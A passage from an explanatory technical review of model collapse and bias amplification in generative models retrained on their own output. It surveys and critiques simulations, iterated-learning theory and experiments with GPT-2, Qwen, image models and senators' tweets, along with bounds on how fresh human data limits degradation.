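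Gilestro measured how far trained networks depart from pure chance and found departures in both directions. An image generator overproduced its most common outputs, as the exaggerating tagger does, so it collapsed faster than sampling error alone would predict. When trained only on its own pictures of digits, it went from thirty distinct kinds of output to one within fifteen generations.

Two networks that generated sequences did the opposite. They spread some probability onto sequences they had never seen, which slowed the collapse but let spurious sequences persist. Counting the surviving rare cases understated the damage to these networks, because a network can still produce every kind of output but in the wrong proportions. Adding one parameter to the simple sampling model, for the strength of the effect in either direction, was enough to reproduce each network's behaviour.

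### A simulation with almost no sampling error

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bias Amplification*, use a simulation to argue that bias can grow without sampling error, which they consider the main cause of collapse. The simulation uses Beta distributions, which are curves between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers. Beta(3, 2) leans toward higher values, with an average of 0.6, and represents biased pre-training data. Beta(2, 2) is symmetrical around 0.5 and represents balanced fine-tuning data.

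They fit a first curve to 100,000 values from the biased distribution. They then fit a second curve to 100,000 values from the balanced one, weighting each value by the height of the first curve at that point. Values that are likely under the pre-trained model therefore count for more. They draw 100,000 new values from the second curve, weight them by that same curve, and use them to fit a third. They continue for ten generations.

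The curves move towards 0.6 and become, in their words, "progressively more peaked". When they repeat the procedure without weights, the curves stay close to Beta(2, 2). Both versions use the same number of values, so the simulation shows that the weights cause the change, rather than sampling error.

It doesn't show amplification without a loss of variety, though. With unlimited values, weighting a curve's own output by its height squares the curve and rescales it, so high points grow relative to low ones in every generation. Generation *k* is then exactly Beta(3 × 2ᵏ + 1, 2 × 2ᵏ + 1), where generation 0 is the model fitted to the balanced data.

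| Curve | Average | Standard deviation | Share of values above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced data | 0.50 | 0.224 | 50% |
| Biased pre-training data | 0.60 | 0.200 | 69% |
| Generation 0 | 0.57 | 0.175 | 66% |
| Generation 1 | 0.58 | 0.137 | 73% |
| Generation 5 | 0.60 | 0.038 | 99% |
| Generation 10 | 0.60 | 0.007 | 100% |

By generation 10, the spread is about a thirtieth of its value in the balanced data. That is collapse under any definition based on shrinking variance, including the late stage that Shumailov and colleagues describe. As with the exaggerating tagger, a steady push leads to near-uniform output, but it does so much faster in the simulation.

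Whether this example shows bias amplification depends on the statistic used to measure bias and the data used for comparison. The average moves away from that of the balanced data but never exceeds the pre-training average of 0.6, so by that measure the model only returns to an old skew. The share of values above 0.5 does exceed the pre-training figure, rising from 69% to 100%. It rises that far because the values narrow around a point above 0.5, so here the growing skew and the shrinking variety are two measurements of the same change.

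The simulation's weights are also an unusual model of training, because they give the most influence to values to which the model already assigns high probability. A language model instead learns most from text to which it assigns low probability. Shumailov and colleagues note that model-generated text usually produces very small gradients, so it changes the next model's parameters little.

### The bias-projection idea

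Wang and colleagues explain the simulation with an idea they call bias projection. They assume that one direction in a model's parameters corresponds to the bias, so that the parameters can be split into a biased part along that direction and an unbiased remainder. The gradient of the loss points towards parameters that fit the training data worse, and each training step moves the opposite way. They define

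*c* = (direction of the biased part) · (gradient of the loss),

where the dot measures how far the two point the same way. If *c* is negative, a step that lowers the loss also lengthens the biased part.

The claim that bias grows when training pushes towards more bias is close to a restatement of the problem, and it doesn't let us predict when that will happen. It also describes single steps, so for loop amplification the push would have to continue over generations. In a large network, a skew in the output need not correspond to one fixed direction in the parameters.

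Ordinary training on a model's own output doesn't supply such a push by itself. If a model draws unlimited text at random from its own probabilities, its current parameters already fit that text as well as any others could, so the gradient and *c* are both zero. A push requires a mismatch between the model and its training data, which can come from the weights in the simulation or from a decoding rule that favours likely tokens.

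Wang and colleagues name sampling error as a second cause of amplification, because outputs that go against the model's bias are rarer and more likely to vanish from a finite sample. Sampling error does amplify bias in most chains, but not on average across all chains. A label with a 1% share often vanishes from a batch of 100, but when it survives, its average share is 1.6%, so its expected share over all batches stays at 1%. Riis proves the same for words in a corpus, where no systematic force drives a rare word towards extinction.

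### Why a steady push needs so much more data

Chance and a steady push also require different amounts of data to limit their effects. Xu and colleagues describe the loop as a random walk in which each generation moves the model's estimate by one step. In the bell curve example with a known variance of 1, if generation *t* uses *n*ₜ values, sampling error moves the average by a random step with variance 1/*n*ₜ.

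Random steps in different directions partly cancel, so their variances add up:

total squared error = 1/*n*₀ + 1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂ + …

In a second example, the estimation method also adds 1/√*n*ₜ in the same direction each time. These steps never cancel, so their full lengths add up:

total shift = 1/√*n*₀ + 1/√*n*₁ + 1/√*n*₂ + …

Suppose the sample size grows as *t* to some power *a*. The terms of the first sum then shrink as 1/*t*ᵃ and those of the second as 1/*t*^(*a*/2). A sum of terms 1/*t*ᵇ stays finite only if *b* is greater than 1, so *a* must exceed 1 to keep the random error bounded and 2 to keep the shift bounded. This gives the two growth rates mentioned earlier.

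The table gives both totals as multiples of the first model's typical random error, for a loop that starts with *n* values.

| Sample size in generation *t* | Random error after 100 generations | After 10,000 | Steady shift after 100 generations | After 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *n* | 10 | 100 | 100 | 10,000 |
| *n* × *t* | 2.5 | 3.3 | 19 | 200 |
| *n* × *t*^1.5 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 10 | 38 |
| *n* × *t*² | 1.6 | 1.6 | 6.2 | 10.8 |
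| *n* × *t*³ | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3.4 | 3.6 |

If the sample size grows as *t*^1.5, the random error has nearly stopped growing by generation 100, but the shift almost quadruples between generations 100 and 10,000. Even growth as fast as *t*² isn't quite enough to stop the shift from growing, although it would require 10,000 times the original data by generation 100.

A test of one generation can't reveal this difference. Xu and colleagues compared two estimation methods with the same expected squared error per step. The first used half of its 200 values and had no systematic error, while the second used all 200 but shifted each estimate by a small constant amount. After 100 generations, the formulas give a squared error in each dimension of 1 for the first method and 50.5 for the second. The second method also moved away from the truth much faster in their simulations.

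Random steps can also undo earlier errors. Xu and colleagues calculated the probability that a later model is closer to the truth than the first one, which trained on real data. When each model estimates a single average from the same number of samples, their formula gives 35% for the second model and 19% for the tenth. Larger synthetic samples raise the probability, but in this example it never exceeds one half.

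How fast the samples must grow depends on how quickly the systematic error shrinks with more data. For many maximum likelihood estimates, it shrinks as 1/*n*, so slightly faster than linear growth is enough to contain it. If the error doesn't shrink at all, no increase in sample size prevents collapse as Xu and colleagues define it. The exaggerating tagger has this kind of error, because how much it exaggerates depends on the current share of nurses and not on how many labels it was trained on.

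### When the learner supplies the direction

Skew can come from the learner as well as from a majority in the data. Cognitive scientists study this with iterated learning, in which each learner infers a pattern from the previous learner's output and then produces examples for the next. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) applies the theory to language models. It builds on a result about Bayesian learners, which combine the data they see with a prior, their expectations before seeing any data. Griffiths and Kalish proved in 2007 that a chain of such learners converges to the prior, wherever it starts.

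In a variant of the nurse example, suppose people use "nurse" for half the workers, so the human data has no skew. Each tagger's prior has the same effect as ten extra labels, nine of them "nurse". After training on 100 labels, of which *k* are "nurse", the tagger estimates the share of "nurse" as (*k* + 9)/110. The expected share is 54% after one generation and 75% after ten, and it approaches 90%, the share in the prior. With 10,000 labels per generation, the expected share is only 50.4% after ten generations, but it still approaches 90% over many more.

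The prior's influence shrinks as 1/*n*, so if the sample size *n* grew faster than linearly, the share would stop moving before it reached the prior. *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning* (2016) reports a related result for language learning. Chains with training sessions of fixed length soon stop learning from the original language, but slowly lengthening the sessions can preserve that language.

Convergence to a prior does not always destroy variety. In the example, the tagger always gives "doctor" a probability of at least 1 in 110, so the label can return after vanishing from a batch, which is impossible for the perfect sampler. *Neutral evolution* (2011) describes a model by Reali and Griffiths in which one number in the prior determines whether learners favour consistent use of a single form or a mixture, so the same process can lead towards a single form or away from it.

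Neural networks are not ideal Bayesian learners, as *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) points out, so the proof doesn't apply to them directly. Ren and colleagues extended it to language models in 2024. According to Guo and colleagues, the extended proof shows that repeated self-training steadily amplifies a model's prior biases, provided that the way the model learns from examples in its prompt approximates Bayesian inference.

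Experiments with networks support the general idea. *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals* (2026) describes an experiment by Carcassi, Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik on quantifiers, words such as "some" and "most". Most simple quantifiers in human languages are monotone. "Some" is monotone because if some nurses are running fast, then some nurses are running. "An even number of" doesn't allow this inference. The researchers ran chains of 300 generations, with ten small networks in each, starting from random quantifiers. Monotone quantifiers still emerged, so the preference must have come from the networks.

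Guo and colleagues tested language models with 7 billion parameters over ten generations. For each generation, they fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same base model so that all began with the same prior. Some chains of models started from ordinary web text and others from artificial text with perfectly regular grammar. The researchers measured how closely differences in sentence structure matched differences in meaning.

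With ordinary text as the starting data, this score rose to 0.47 by the third generation and fell to 0.31 by the tenth. With the regular text, it started at 0.52, rose to 0.54 and fell to 0.33. The similar end points suggest that the model influenced where the chains went more than the starting data did, although ten generations are too few to show that they had settled. Because the score rose before it fell, a forecast based on the first few generations would have got the direction wrong.

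## Experiments that track bias and quality in the same loop

To test whether bias and quality worsen together in a real model, researchers have to retrain it for several generations and measure both each time. Wang and colleagues, whose weighted-likelihood simulation appears in the previous section, did this with GPT-2 and concluded that bias amplification and model collapse have different causes. Other teams ran related experiments with biographies, images and tweets. Their results are more mixed and depend heavily on what each team kept fixed from one generation to the next.

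### Political lean in GPT-2's news articles

Wang and colleagues started with 1,518 US political news articles from 2012 to 2018. They used AllSides, which rates the political lean of news outlets, to pick 506 articles each from left-leaning, centre and right-leaning outlets. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on these articles to produce generation 0. That model generated one synthetic article for each human one, generation 1 was trained only on the synthetic articles, and the process repeated up to generation 10.

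Every generation still used the human articles as prompts. As in Shumailov and colleagues' OPT-125M experiment, the current model continued each 64-token block of the original text, and the researchers joined the continuations into a new article. Decoding was deterministic, so a model always continued a given block in the same way.

To measure bias, the researchers trained a classifier on other articles from the same collection and used it to label each synthetic article as left, centre or right. The classifier scored 0.92 on held-out human articles using F1, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1. To measure quality, they used a "gibberish detector" that scores each sentence from 0 (meaningless) to 3 (clear), and averaged the scores.

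| Source of the articles | Right-leaning share |
|---|---|
| Human articles | 33.3% |
| GPT-2 before fine-tuning | 46.8% |
| Generation 0, trained on the human articles | 53.7% |
| Generation 6, the peak | 67.6% |
| Generation 10, with 10% real articles in each round | 41.9% |
| Generation 10, with all earlier data kept | 42.7% |

GPT-2 had a right-leaning bias before the loop began, and fine-tuning it on balanced articles increased that bias. In generation 0, the share of right-leaning articles was 20 points above the human share, and it rose another 14 points over the next six generations. Centre articles stayed at about 35% throughout, so left-leaning articles had almost vanished by generation 6. The loss of a whole cluster is one of the definitions of collapse that Schaeffer and colleagues collected, so even this experiment does not cleanly separate political bias from collapse.

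Text quality fell over the same generations. The human version of one article about Islamic State scored 2.81. Generation 0's version scored 2.58, generation 4's scored 2.01, and generation 10's, which repeated "the Iraqi" over and over, scored 1.24. Average perplexity also fell because repetitive text is easy to predict, although lower perplexity normally indicates better text.

This decline makes the later bias figures hard to interpret, because the classifier was trained on coherent journalism. Generation 10's version of an article about Donald Trump's immigration policy consists largely of the words "the president", but the classifier still rated it 58% likely to be right-leaning. The rise in the early generations, when more of the text was readable, is better evidence of a political shift.

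Wang and colleagues also tried three remedies. Deliberate overfitting, which Taori and Hashimoto had used to stabilise beam search, reduced the rightward lean in early generations but not in later ones, and it made the text worse. Including a random 10% of the real articles in each round prevented collapse and brought the right-leaning share down to about 42%. Keeping all the earlier data did the same.

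### The centre-only run

The evidence that bias can grow without collapse comes from a second run, in which Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on 1,518 articles from centre outlets only and again included 10% real articles in each round. Text quality held up, but the share of centre-leaning output rose from 72.9% at generation 0 to 88.2% at generation 10. They count this increase as bias amplification that adding real articles did not stop.

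All the human articles in this run came from centre outlets. The gap between the centre share of the output and that of the human data shrank from 27.1 points to 11.8. Bias therefore fell under Taori and Hashimoto's definition, which compares the output with the original human data. It rose only when compared with a stated ideal of an even split between left, centre and right.

The first run shows the same pattern. With 10% real articles in each round, the right-leaning share moved from 20.4 to 8.6 points above the human share. In both runs the gap to the human data shrank by a little over half. The remedy appears to succeed in only one run because only that run's human articles were balanced.

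The remaining gap in the centre-only run may also be smaller than it looks, because the classifier mislabels some human articles too. If it correctly labels roughly nine in ten centre articles, then the human articles would score close to 88.2%.

Wang and colleagues conclude that if the real data is skewed, adding more of it in each round reinforces the skew. That conclusion holds despite this objection, but it describes something closer to bias inheritance than to loop amplification. To show loop amplification without collapse, a run would have to move the skew away from the human data while quality held steady, and neither run with real articles ended that way.

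Their explanation for the difference between the two failures has another weakness. They argue that sampling error causes collapse and that real articles help by reducing it. But GPT-2's decoding in this experiment was deterministic and the prompts never changed, so the models generated text without random sampling. The collapse more likely came from imperfect training and, as with OPT-125M, from the decoding rule, which could also have increased the political lean.

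### Counting neurons

Wang and colleagues also looked for separate mechanisms inside the models. They examined the same 9,216 neurons in 66 versions of GPT-2, which came from six runs of 11 generations each. These neurons were the 768 outputs of one kind of layer in each of GPT-2's 12 blocks. For each neuron, they tested whether changes in its weight from one generation to the next correlated with changes in political lean and, separately, with changes in text quality.

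At the usual 5% significance threshold, 3,243 neurons tracked bias, 1,033 tracked quality and 389 tracked both. Wang and colleagues describe the overlap as limited and infer that largely distinct groups of neurons drive the two problems.

However, two lists of these sizes drawn at random would share about 3,243 × 1,033 / 9,216 = 364 neurons. The actual overlap is slightly larger, since 38% of the neurons that tracked quality also tracked bias, compared with 35% of all neurons. If bias and quality depended on separate groups of neurons, the overlap should be well below 364. The result suggests instead that whether a neuron tracks quality is almost unrelated to whether it tracks bias.

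The lists also contain false positives. A 5% threshold applied to 9,216 neurons would flag about 461 of them even if none were related to quality, and the researchers describe no correction for multiple tests. Up to 45% of the quality list and 14% of the bias list could be noise. False positives that are unrelated between the two lists also bring the overlap closer to the chance level, whatever the true relationship.

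A second test used the neurons' activation values (how strongly they respond) instead of their weights. It linked 3,062 neurons to bias and only 2 to quality, which Wang and colleagues call particularly strong evidence for separate pathways. But about 461 neurons should have been linked to quality by chance alone. So low a count suggests that the tests on individual neurons are far from independent, probably because many neurons change together from one generation to the next. The counts can then vary widely for reasons unrelated to bias or quality.

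In the abstract of the published version, Wang and colleagues call the two sets of neurons "responsible" for collapse and amplification, but a correlation can't establish that. A more direct test would be to switch off the neurons on the bias list and check whether the political lean disappears while the text stays readable. Even if it did, collapse and amplification could still share a cause, such as the decoding rule, because one cause can alter different neurons and produce both effects.

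### Gender gaps in generated biographies

Proskurina and colleagues, whose biography experiment above showed growing gender bias, claim that bias can grow before the usual signs of model collapse appear. They call this failure "fairness collapse."

They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, on 27,752 human biographies, with equal numbers from 28 professions. The model then wrote synthetic biographies in one of two ways. In seeded generation, it received the first 30 tokens of a human biography and wrote the rest, so on average about half of each text was synthetic. In few-shot generation, it received three human biographies from one profession as examples and wrote a new one from scratch.

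The researchers combined each method with two kinds of loop. In the recursive loop, they kept training the same model on its latest output. In the iterative loop, they restarted from the same earlier model each time, so only the text carried over between rounds. As a control, they trained a model repeatedly on the human biographies alone.

To measure bias, they had the model read human-written biographies it hadn't trained on and choose between the person's real profession and a similar one, such as nurse and physician. For each profession, they calculated the difference between the model's accuracy on men's biographies and on women's. They combined the 28 differences into a single gap in percentage points by squaring them, averaging the squares and taking the square root.

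In the seeded recursive run, this gap rose from 13.18 to 19.38 over five rounds. Attorneys and nurses account for about two-thirds of the increase in the squared differences. The model recognised male attorneys more often than female ones, by 21 points at the start and 49 at the end. The only alternative it could choose for an attorney was "paralegal". For nurses, the difference in women's favour grew from 9 points to 43. Both changes strengthen familiar stereotypes. Vocabulary variety changed fairly little in most professions.

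### Did fairness fail first?

In the same run, perplexity improved from 16.07 to 10.55. Proskurina and colleagues take this as a sign that the model seemed healthy while its bias grew. But they measured perplexity on each round's training data, which after the first round was text the model had generated. Lower perplexity on that text can be a symptom of collapse, as it was with GPT-2. Perplexity on human-written biographies that the model had never seen would have been a better test.

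General ability declined, with the score on MMLU falling from 42.14 to 32.08. MMLU is a set of multiple-choice questions on subjects such as law and medicine, on which random guessing scores 25%.

The human-only control helps explain both trends. Its first entry is the shared starting model, so it covers four further rounds, and the table compares all the runs after those four rounds.

| Training after the first round | Fairness gap | Perplexity | MMLU |
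|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 13.18 | 16.07 | 42.14 |
| Human biographies only | 12.57 | 12.01 | 34.57 |
| Recursive, seeded | 20.37 | 11.47 | 33.82 |
| Recursive, few-shot | 13.93 | 11.48 | 26.85 |
| Iterative, seeded | 18.34 | 15.95 | 39.27 |
| Iterative, few-shot | 19.66 | 14.47 | 39.42 |

The control and the seeded recursive run end up with nearly the same perplexity and MMLU scores, so most of the decline in general ability comes from repeated training on a narrow set of biographies, whether or not the text is synthetic. The two runs differ in their fairness gap, which stayed between 11 and 13 in the control but reached 20 with synthetic text. This comparison is the best evidence in the study that synthetic text increased the bias.

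The control also gives some support to the claim about timing, because bias rose before the synthetic text caused any extra loss of ability. In the few-shot recursive run, the fairness gap had risen to 18.82 by the second round, while MMLU was still about level with the control (38.8 against 38.19). MMLU then dropped to 29.23 in the third round, seven points below the control.

But the gap then shrank, and by the fifth round it was back to 13.45, close to where it started, while MMLU had fallen to 24.63, no better than guessing. To someone using the fairness gap as an early warning, the problem would have seemed to correct itself as the model got worse. A model that makes more mistakes about everyone can treat men and women more equally, as happened with the fixed labeller in Wyllie and colleagues' image chains. That may explain part of the fall in the gap, though the model still chose the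 right profession 72% of the time, well above the 50% expected from guessing.

The other bias measures don't all agree. A score from SoFA, a benchmark of gender stereotypes, doubled in the seeded recursive run, from 0.509 to 1.020. On the CrowS-Pairs test, the model preferred the more stereotyped of two sentences 57.8% of the time at the start and 55.6% at the end. The gap between how well the model predicted men's and women's biographies grew from 0.093 to 0.106, but it grew almost as much in the control, to 0.103, so synthetic text can't have caused most of that change.

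In the iterative runs, the gap seems to have risen mostly in the first round rather than climbing steadily. With seeded text, it jumped to 17.5 in the first round, dipped to 14.2 in the third and was 17.9 in the fifth. This fits Roe and colleagues' finding that traits seldom grew when each cycle began from a fresh copy of the model. The tables have no error bars, and swings of three or four points between neighbouring rounds suggest that small differences between runs mean little.

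### Generated images in a single round

Results for images are less consistent. In *Would Deep Generative Models Amplify Bias in Future Models?*, Chen, Hirota and colleagues (2024) replaced 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of the images in existing training sets with images from Stable Diffusion. They used the original human captions as prompts and kept those captions in the training data. They trained new models on each mixture but didn't feed the results back into training, so the study covers only one round of contamination.

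The larger test used about 2.8 million captioned web images to train OpenCLIP, a model that learns to match pictures with descriptions. The model's ability to find the right picture for a caption stayed about the same at every level of replacement. The accuracy gap between age groups widened, the gap between men and women narrowed on one test set, and the gap between lighter and darker skin stayed constant. By Chen and colleagues' count, half of their bias results showed no clear trend.

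They also trained two captioning models, ClipCap and a standard Transformer. They measured quality with scores such as CIDEr, which compares a caption's wording with human captions. To measure bias, they removed words such as "woman" from the captions and had a classifier guess the person's gender or skin tone from the remaining text. The leakage score is how much better the classifier does on the model's captions than on human ones.

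| Generated images | ClipCap: CIDEr | Gender leakage | Skin-tone leakage | Transformer: CIDEr | Gender leakage | Skin-tone leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 105.0 | 3.6 | 1.1 | 92.0 | 3.6 | 2.2 |
| 20% | 105.1 | 3.8 | 1.9 | 92.1 | 7.6 | 1.6 |
| 80% | 102.4 | 4.1 | 2.0 | 87.7 | 3.9 | 1.9 |
| 100% | 84.6 | 3.5 | 3.1 | 70.3 | 2.2 | 2.2 |

Quality declined slowly until no real pictures were left, then dropped sharply. The quality scores did not predict the bias scores. Gender leakage in the Transformer doubled at 20% synthetic images, when quality was unchanged, and was lowest at 100%, when quality was worst. Skin-tone leakage nearly tripled in ClipCap but ended where it started in the Transformer.

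Chen and colleagues suggest two reasons for the mixed results. The original photos were already skewed, with more than twice as many men as women and nine times as many people with lighter skin as with darker skin in one set. If Stable Diffusion's pictures have similar skews, replacing photos with them changes little. Stable Diffusion also tended to blur faces in pictures of several people, which hides signs of gender and age that a model might otherwise learn. If this blurring reduces the bias, a better image generator could bring it back.

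### Image classifiers over ten generations

Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Will the Inclusion of Generated Data Amplify Bias Across Generations*, ran a retraining loop for ten generations on two sets of small images and for four on a set of larger photos. In each generation, they trained a new image generator on the current dataset, added its pictures to that dataset, and trained several classifiers on the result. They kept all the original pictures but only the three latest batches of generated ones, and they filtered out poor pictures.

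The first dataset contained handwritten digits coloured red, green or blue, with the colours spread evenly in one version and unevenly in the other. Accuracy and standard fairness scores mostly improved over the generations. Accuracy on the worst-served subgroups depended on the classifier. With even colours, it rose for the large networks VGG-19 and ResNet-50 and fell for smaller ones. With uneven colours, it fell sharply for VGG-19 and rose for the smaller AlexNet.

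The second set, CIFAR-20/100, has small photos in 20 classes, and each class contains five hidden subgroups. When the researchers trained classifiers from scratch, accuracy fell, by up to 20% for the smallest network, LeNet, but the differences in accuracy between subgroups shrank for every one of these classifiers. Classifiers that started from pre-trained weights lost accuracy faster, and more of them became less fair.

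When accuracy falls, fairness measures can move in opposite directions. Suppose a classifier is right about 80% of one subgroup and 60% of another, and both figures later fall, to 30% and 20%. The difference between the subgroups has shrunk from 20 points to 10, but the ratio has risen from 1.33 to 1.5. LeNet's results fit this pattern, improving on the measures based on differences and getting worse on the one based on ratios.

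The third set, Hard ImageNet, contains photos in which the background reveals what the object is, so a classifier can score well without recognising the object. Accuracy tended to fall over the four generations, though smaller networks improved at first. All the classifiers came to rely less on the background, so this bias shrank as accuracy declined.

To account for these differences, Zhang and colleagues conjecture that

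next generation's bias = (1 − γ)(1 + δ_D + δ_Q(1 − *q*) + δ_U*u*) × current bias.

Here γ is the model's capacity to reduce bias, *q* is the quality of the generated data, *u* is how far the generator overproduces common cases, and the three δ terms are constants, one of which reflects the bias in the dataset. Bias grows if the factor in front is above 1 and shrinks if below 1. The researchers didn't fit the formula to their results, so it organises the possible causes but doesn't predict what a given loop will do. It also can't represent a model that starts with no bias and acquires some, or a bias that changes direction while the factor is positive.

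### When the human data decides the direction

In *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs*, Kovač, Perez and colleagues (2025) found a bias that changed direction. Most loop experiments use a single human dataset, but the researchers varied the dataset to see how much the outcome depends on it.

For the political part of their study, the researchers used 2021 tweets by US senators. A larger language model, Llama-3.3-70B, scored each tweet from 0 (radical left) to 100 (radical right), with 50 as neutral. They built five datasets in which 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the tweets came from the left-leaning half of the collection.

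Each chain ran for 20 generations. In every generation, the researchers fine-tuned a fresh copy of one of four base models, with 1 to 2 billion parameters, on 4,000 tweets drawn from a pool of all those collected so far. They added the model's tweets and new human tweets to the pool.

When the human tweets were strongly left-wing or strongly right-wing, the output drifted towards neutral, so bias shrank. When they were moderately left-wing, the output became more left-wing. When they were moderately right-wing, the output ended up left-wing.

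All three outcomes could come from one tendency. Suppose, for example, that every chain drifts towards a score of 40. Human tweets that average 20 or 80 would then lead to more moderate output, tweets that average 45 to output further from neutral, and tweets that average 52 to output on the other side of neutral. Iterated learning predicts this when a learner's prior pulls each generation the same way. Kovač and colleagues describe a similar pattern, with one pull towards neutral tweets and another towards the left. When they excluded neutral tweets from the analysis, the leftward pull was stronger. Chains that used only one of the four base models gave similar results, with a slightly stronger pull for Falcon3 and a weaker one for Llama.

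The leftward shift is the opposite of what happened with GPT-2, a much older model trained on different data. Neither experiment shows that retraining generally moves political content to the left or to the right.

The drift towards neutral also reduced variety. Neutral tweets became more common, extreme ones at both ends became rarer, and the share of moderately partisan ones hardly changed. The average became less biased because the tails were disappearing. A researcher who tracked only the average would report an improvement and miss the early collapse in the tails.

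In other runs, Kovač and colleagues measured quality and variety of meaning. With general tweets, both fell further as the synthetic share of each new batch rose. There was almost no effect at one-sixteenth, and the losses levelled off at one-half. The senators' tweets lost little of either, so they were fairly resistant to the usual forms of collapse, yet their political lean still shifted. This is better evidence than GPT-2's centre-only run that bias can move separately from collapse.

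To find out which features of the human data matter, the researchers ran 1,600 chains on 800 subsets of tweets, Reddit posts and Wikipedia paragraphs. Losses tended to be larger where the human texts used more varied wording, and smaller where the texts were of higher quality. More varied meaning was also associated with smaller losses in most of the analyses where it had a clear effect. When they trained models on all three sources together, only 3 of the 21 significant effects linked the features of one source to losses in another. This suggests that retraining could damage a model's Reddit posts while leaving its encyclopedia entries mostly intact.

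### Small models, short chains, single biases

None of the language models in these loops has more than 2 billion parameters, and the longest chain ran for 20 generations. Chen and colleagues trained OpenCLIP on less than a hundredth of the roughly 400 million images used to train the original CLIP. The language models had also already learned from large amounts of human text before the teams fine-tuned them on thousands of short documents, so their leanings may partly come from that earlier training. Synthetic text from the web enters models mainly through pre-training, when a model has no earlier training.

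Most of the studies follow one kind of bias at a time, such as political lean or the association between gender and occupation. Chen and colleagues measured four kinds, but separately, so they couldn't detect, for example, a skew that affects only older women. A loop could reduce the bias a researcher measures while increasing another.

Kovač and colleagues compared their quality scores with human ratings but report no such check for the political lean scores, which come from Llama-3.3-70B. If the model's neutral point is too far to one side, some chains that appear to amplify a bias may actually be reducing it.

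The chains also leave out the models' users. Users may abandon a model that writes badly, which would keep its output off the web. They may also abandon one that serves them badly, which leads to what Wyllie and colleagues call disparity amplification. *Observations and Remedies for Large Language Model Bias in Self-Consuming Performative Loop* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) studies this second kind of loop in language models.

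## What human data and filtering can and cannot repair

A steady supply of new human data can stop model collapse, and in theory it lets models keep improving even when most of each new batch is synthetic. It can't remove a bias that the human data contains. It is also less effective against collapse when people or programs choose which model outputs go back into the training set.

### When human and synthetic data both keep arriving

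Wang, Niu and Li (2026), in *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?*, analysed accumulation with fresh human data. Writing α for the human share of each new batch, they proved that after *t* rounds, the distance between the model's distribution and the real one is at most a constant times

*t*^(−min(*p*, α)),

with an extra factor of log *t* when *p* and α are equal. The number *p* describes how fast the learner improves on clean data. Given *n* human examples and nothing else, its error shrinks at least as fast as *n*^(−*p*).

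If *p* is 0.5, a learner with clean data needs four times as many rounds to halve its error. If only a quarter of each batch is human data, α is 0.25 and the error bound shrinks as *t*^(−0.25), so halving the bound takes 16 times as many rounds. Once α is above 0.5, more human data no longer improves the rate, because it is limited by how fast the learner improves on clean data.

The slowdown occurs because models copy old errors into new data. Suppose every model reproduces its training set perfectly, including some errors from the first round. Between rounds 100 and 200 the set doubles, but three-quarters of the new examples are synthetic and contain errors at about the current rate. The total error therefore grows by a factor of 2^0.75, or 1.68, and the average error falls by only 16%. In general, the total error grows as *t*^(1−α) and the set grows as *t*, so the average error falls as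 *t*^(−α).

By mid-2025 about 35% of new websites contained AI text, according to Dolezal and colleagues, which would put α near 0.65. If α stayed there and *p* were 0.5, the theorem would guarantee the same rate as clean data, but the error could still be larger. In the worst case, where the errors of successive models never cancel, the inequalities in the proof allow an eventual error (1 − *p*)/(α − *p*) times that of a learner given equally many purely human examples. With *p* at 0.5, that factor is 3.3 when α is 0.65 and 10 when α is 0.55.

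The theorem makes two main assumptions. First, the learner must recover any distribution in a broad class at rate *p*. That class must include mixtures, because the training set is a mixture of human data and earlier models' output. Second, under the chosen measure of distance, a blend of several distributions must never be further from the truth than its parts are on average. Many common measures meet this condition, including the Wasserstein distance. But Wang, Niu and Li acknowledge that their theory doesn't directly cover training methods based on likelihood or cross-entropy, which developers normally use to pre-train language models.

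Their experiments partly fill this gap. In simulations with a simple two-humped distribution, they added 50 real values per round for 2,000 rounds and varied α from 0.1 to 1. The measured rates for three kinds of learner broadly matched the theory. They then trained a diffusion model on handwritten digits for 300 rounds of 300 images. Its pictures improved when each round included some real images and collapsed when none did.

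For text, the researchers fine-tuned a GPT model with 125 million parameters on Wikipedia articles for 50 rounds. When later rounds included no human text, the variety of its output fell almost to zero. With 10% human text in each round, its output stayed varied and its perplexity on unseen articles kept falling. But in both the image and text tests, each round continued training the existing model on only the newest batch. The researchers argue that data accumulates through the model's parameters, but a network can lose what it learned from old batches, which a growing archive would keep.

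### A bias that persists

The same theorem predicts that if people keep supplying data with the same bias, the model will converge to that biased distribution at the same rate as before. The output keeps its variety and the bias stops changing, so there is neither collapse nor lasting amplification. The bias still passes from one generation to the next, which is bias inheritance.

Wang, Niu and Li also consider human data that improves over time, for instance because developers collect it from more varied sources. If its distance from the target shrinks as *t*^(−*q*), the model's distance shrinks as

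*t*^(−min(*p*, *q*, α)),

again with a factor of log *t* when the smaller of *p* and *q* equals α. The slowest of the three processes sets the pace. With *p* = 0.5, α = 0.75 and *q* = 0.2, halving the error takes 32 times as many rounds.

Even if people stop labeling with bias immediately, the training data can stay biased for a long time. Suppose half of a group of healthcare workers are nurses, but two-thirds of the 1,000 labels in an archive are "nurse." Each round then adds 1,000 labels, some from a tagger that reproduces the archive's proportions exactly and the rest from people who now label without bias. The table gives the calculated share of "nurse" labels in the archive.

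| Source of new labels | At the start | After 10 rounds | After 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| People only | 66.7% | 51.5% | 50.2% |
| Half people, half tagger | 66.7% | 55.6% | 51.9% |
| One-fifth people, four-fifths tagger | 66.7% | 61.0% | 57.1% |

The tagger never amplifies the bias, but it keeps labelling new pictures with the old bias. After 100 rounds in which the tagger supplies four-fifths of the labels, over 40% of the original bias remains, compared with 1% if people supply them all. Correcting the source of the data therefore works much faster when few of the labels come from the tagger.

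The only evidence for the biased version of the theorem comes from simulations in which the researchers mixed a shrinking amount of data from a third bell curve into the real data. They didn't track social or political skew in their image and text experiments.

### Why a skew can outlast fresh human data

Wang, Niu and Li assume a learner whose error disappears with enough data. The tagger that always picks the most likely label keeps exaggerating the nurses' share however much human data is added, because it makes the same error on a million pictures as on a thousand. Its *p* is therefore zero, and the formula predicts no improvement.

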